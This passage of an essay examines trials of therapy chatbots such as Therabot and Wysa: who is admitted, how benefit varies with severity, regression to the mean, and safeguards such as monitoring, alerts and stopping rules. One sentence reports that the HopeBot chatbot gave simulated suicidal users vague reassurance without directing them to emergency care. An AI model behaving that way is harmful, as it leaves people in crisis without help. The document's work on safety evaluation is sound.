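Heinz imagines a similar role for Therabot. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist* (2026), a reprint of the Valley News article, he describes a patient who leaves a session with an exercise and does it with the chatbot. This would take much less of a therapist's time than ExpandXR, but the therapist would not see problems as they happened.

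### Where the boundary moved

The next table compares the entry rules of the two randomized trials.

| Group | Therabot | Wysa |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical-level depression or anxiety | Admitted | Admitted up to a score of 15 |
| Severe depression | Excluded | Excluded |
| People already in treatment | Admitted | Admitted from the therapy waiting list, but not from recent specialist care |
| Suicidal ideation | Excluded | Excluded |
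| Psychosis | Excluded | Excluded if current or in the past six months |

Both trials moved the limit of eligibility from people without a disorder to people with moderate depression or anxiety. Neither would have accepted the warehouse worker who scores 22 on the PHQ-9, even though he has no suicidal thoughts. The Wysa trial would have excluded the accountant if its team counted bipolar disorder as a major mental illness. The Therabot trial might have accepted him because he was not manic. Therabot-CALM admits people with a substance use disorder, but only if the disorder rarely involves dangerous withdrawal.

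### Whether benefit depends on severity

Feng and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots had larger benefits in clinical and subclinical samples. Sohn, Ha and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots in the management of depressive and anxiety symptoms*, which covered a larger set of 39 randomized trials, 38 of which measured depression. These findings suggest that excluding people with more than mild symptoms could deny them a meaningful benefit.

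| Sample | Effect on depression, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 0.64 | 0.20 to 1.09 |
| Subclinical | 0.34 | 0.13 to 0.55 |
| Nonclinical | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

"Clinical" covers very different people, so this table is not a scale of severity. Of the ten clinical trials, five enrolled people with physical conditions such as diabetes, Parkinson's disease or chronic pain. Others were about insomnia, panic disorder and eating disorders. Only two, the Therabot trial and a trial with 17 participants, recruited people for depression or generalized anxiety.

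The labels are also inconsistent. The review classes the Therabot trial as clinical, although one of its three groups was only at high risk of an eating disorder, but classes the Tessa trial, where all the women were at high risk of one, as nonclinical. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a clinical study as one that recruits from a hospital, clinic or counseling center, whether the patients' conditions are mental or physical. A trial that recruits depressed people through social media doesn't clearly fit that definition.

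Sohn's results also provide very little evidence about generative chatbots in patients, because only eight of the 39 trials tested a generative system and, of those, only the Therabot trial had a clinical sample. Zhang's team pooled 14 trials of generative chatbots and found an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95% interval that began just above zero. They estimated that the true effect in a new setting could range from −0.85, a large harm, to 1.67, a very large benefit. With that much variation, one good trial is weak evidence of how another chatbot will affect another group of patients.

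Bias may have inflated the benefits too. Sohn and colleagues judged 35 of the 39 trials to be at high risk of bias, mostly because participants rated their own symptoms and knew which treatment they had received. They also found signs that small trials with disappointing depression results had gone unpublished. Twenty-three of the trials reported no systematic safety monitoring, so there is no comparable estimate of harm to weigh against the pooled benefit.

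### Regression to the mean

Sohn's team warn that the larger improvement in clinical samples may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores to score closer to the average the next time, even without treatment. A PHQ-9 score of 20 usually reflects both a person's typical mood and an unusually bad fortnight, which is unlikely to persist.

For scores with a stable average and spread, the expected second score is

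m + r(x − m)

where x is the first score, m is the average in the group from which the person comes, and r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Suppose applicants average 9 on the PHQ-9 and the correlation is 0.75, about what the psychiatric hospital study found over two weeks.

| First score | Expected second score | Change with no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.25 | 2.75 points lower |
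| 14 | 12.75 | 1.25 points lower |
| 5 | 6 | 1 point higher |

In a study with no control group, the most depressed participants would improve most even if the chatbot did nothing. Any trial that admits only people above a certain symptom score will also enroll many of them at a bad time, so the whole sample will tend to improve. This may be one reason the Therabot trial's waitlist group got better.

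Random assignment largely removes the problem of regression to the mean. If both groups start with an average score of 20, regression lowers both by the same amount, so the difference between them is unaffected. Sohn and colleagues compared chatbot groups with control groups, so regression to the mean is a weaker objection to their result than they suggest. The greater concern is that the clinical trials differed from the others in many ways besides severity, including the chatbots used and the conditions treated. People with few symptoms also have little room to improve.

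A better test is to compare the chatbot's benefit in more and less severely ill people within one trial. Suppose severely depressed participants improve by eight points with a chatbot and five without it, while mildly depressed participants improve by four with it and one without. Among those using the chatbot, the severe group improves twice as much, but the chatbot's benefit is three points in both groups. The full trial of STARS compared benefit this way and found that it depended little on severity, though STARS is rule-based.

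Testing whether a chatbot's benefit depends on severity requires a large sample. In a trial of 200 people whose changes in PHQ-9 scores varied as much as they did with Therabot, the margin of error would be about ±1.7 points for the overall benefit and about ±3.3 points for the difference in benefit between the more and less severe halves. A trial of that size could miss a difference nearly as large as Therabot's overall benefit.

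### How often studies use each safeguard

The chatbots in the 21 studies reviewed by Olisaeloka and colleagues had more safeguards in their software than in their staffing.

| Measure | Studies | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on selected material | 12 | Can fail on messages unlike that material |
| Written instructions to the model | 9 | Cheap, but unexpected messages can defeat them |
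| Human oversight during use | 7, one of them light | Staff time |
| Exclusion for suicidal ideation | 5 | Provides no evidence on the people excluded |
| Formal monitoring of adverse events | 2 | Staff time and follow-up |

No study defined what would count as an adverse event for a generative chatbot. Few tested the finished system before people used it, and the accuracy of the crisis-detection software was mostly unknown or unreported. HopeBot, which relied on written instructions, gave simulated suicidal users vague reassurance instead of directing them to emergency care.

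Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that chatbots with several layers of protection did better than those with one. That is likely, but the evidence is weak because the studies had different users and most did not look for harm systematically. To find out what a safeguard adds, researchers would have to compare the same chatbot with and without it, using simulated patients if leaving it out would be dangerous.

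### How safeguards could replace exclusion

Suppose a team wants to admit the warehouse worker to an eight-week trial of a generative chatbot. He is severely depressed and has no therapist, but he has no suicidal thoughts when he applies.

The team would check his risk repeatedly, as the SAFE framework recommends. He could answer a few questions about mood and suicide each week, then more detailed ones about plans and intent if an answer was worrying. In the Wysa trial, researchers phoned patients at three weeks and sent the next questionnaire at twelve, so someone who became suicidal in week five and told nobody could have gone unnoticed for almost two months. Weekly questions take little effort, but people skip them, so a missed answer should also lead to a call.

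Staff would review his messages and the chatbot's replies. Reading everything, as the Therabot team did, is the most thorough method, but Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt it can work on a large scale. At 15 seconds per exchange, 27,500 exchanges would take about 115 hours to read. If a million people each wrote as much as the average Therabot participant, staff would need more than a million hours to read it all.

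Software can reduce this work by flagging the exchanges that staff should read. Suppose 40 of those 27,500 exchanges are dangerous, and the software flags 36 of them along with 2% of the harmless ones. Staff would then read fewer than 600 exchanges but miss four dangerous ones. The makers of Clare R, a German chatbot, deliberately set its filter to flag too much, so it misses fewer dangerous exchanges but gives staff more to read. A team could also read everything for the first 50 participants, measure what the software misses, and only then rely on it.

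An alert is useful only if somebody responds to it, so the plan should state who will phone the participant, how soon, and what they will do if the participant doesn't answer. In the body dysmorphic disorder trial, a clinician called within 24 hours. A chatbot user may write at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, so the team must either pay for round-the-clock cover or tell participants when nobody is monitoring alerts. Many of the systems in the review only gave out a helpline number, which costs almost nothing but leaves the person in crisis to make the call.

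Stopping rules determine when the chatbot must be switched off. For the worker, that might be after a five-point rise in his PHQ-9 score, a suicide plan or any sign of mania. A clinician would then take over, and the researchers would keep recording how he was doing so that the results included the people who did worst. Clare R blocks further use when it detects a safety concern. This prevents more bad replies but could feel like rejection to someone in distress, so a person should follow up at once.

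The trial as a whole also needs a stopping rule. For example, the team could pause if 4 of the first 20 participants got seriously worse. If 5% would get that much worse anyway, a harmless chatbot would trigger a pause less than 2% of the time. If the chatbot raised the rate to 30%, the trial would pause about 89% of the time. But if it raised the rate to 15%, the trial would continue about two times in three. Because such a small group can reveal a large increase in risk but not reliably a moderate one, the team would still need a control group.

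Because the worker has no other care, the team would arrange for him to see a doctor or therapist when he joined. This would make the trial safer, and it may be the part of the trial that helps him most. It would also make the chatbot's effect harder to detect, as happened in the Wysa trial, because both groups would receive treatment that works. The trial would have to be larger, and it would not show how the chatbot affects people who use it with no other help.

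Finally, the team could admit people in stages. It might begin with moderate depression, as the Therabot trial did, and then add severe depression without suicidal thoughts. The evidence from online courses is fairly reassuring for this second group. People with passive thoughts of death could follow, and then people with stable bipolar disorder whose clinicians had agreed to watch for mania. Before each stage, an independent committee would compare serious events in the chatbot and control groups and decide whether to go on.

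Each stage needs enough people to justify the next. If none of the 15 participants in the Therabot-CALM trial has a serious adverse event, the 95% upper bound on the risk will be about 18%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes about 60 people without an event, and the count starts again with each new group.
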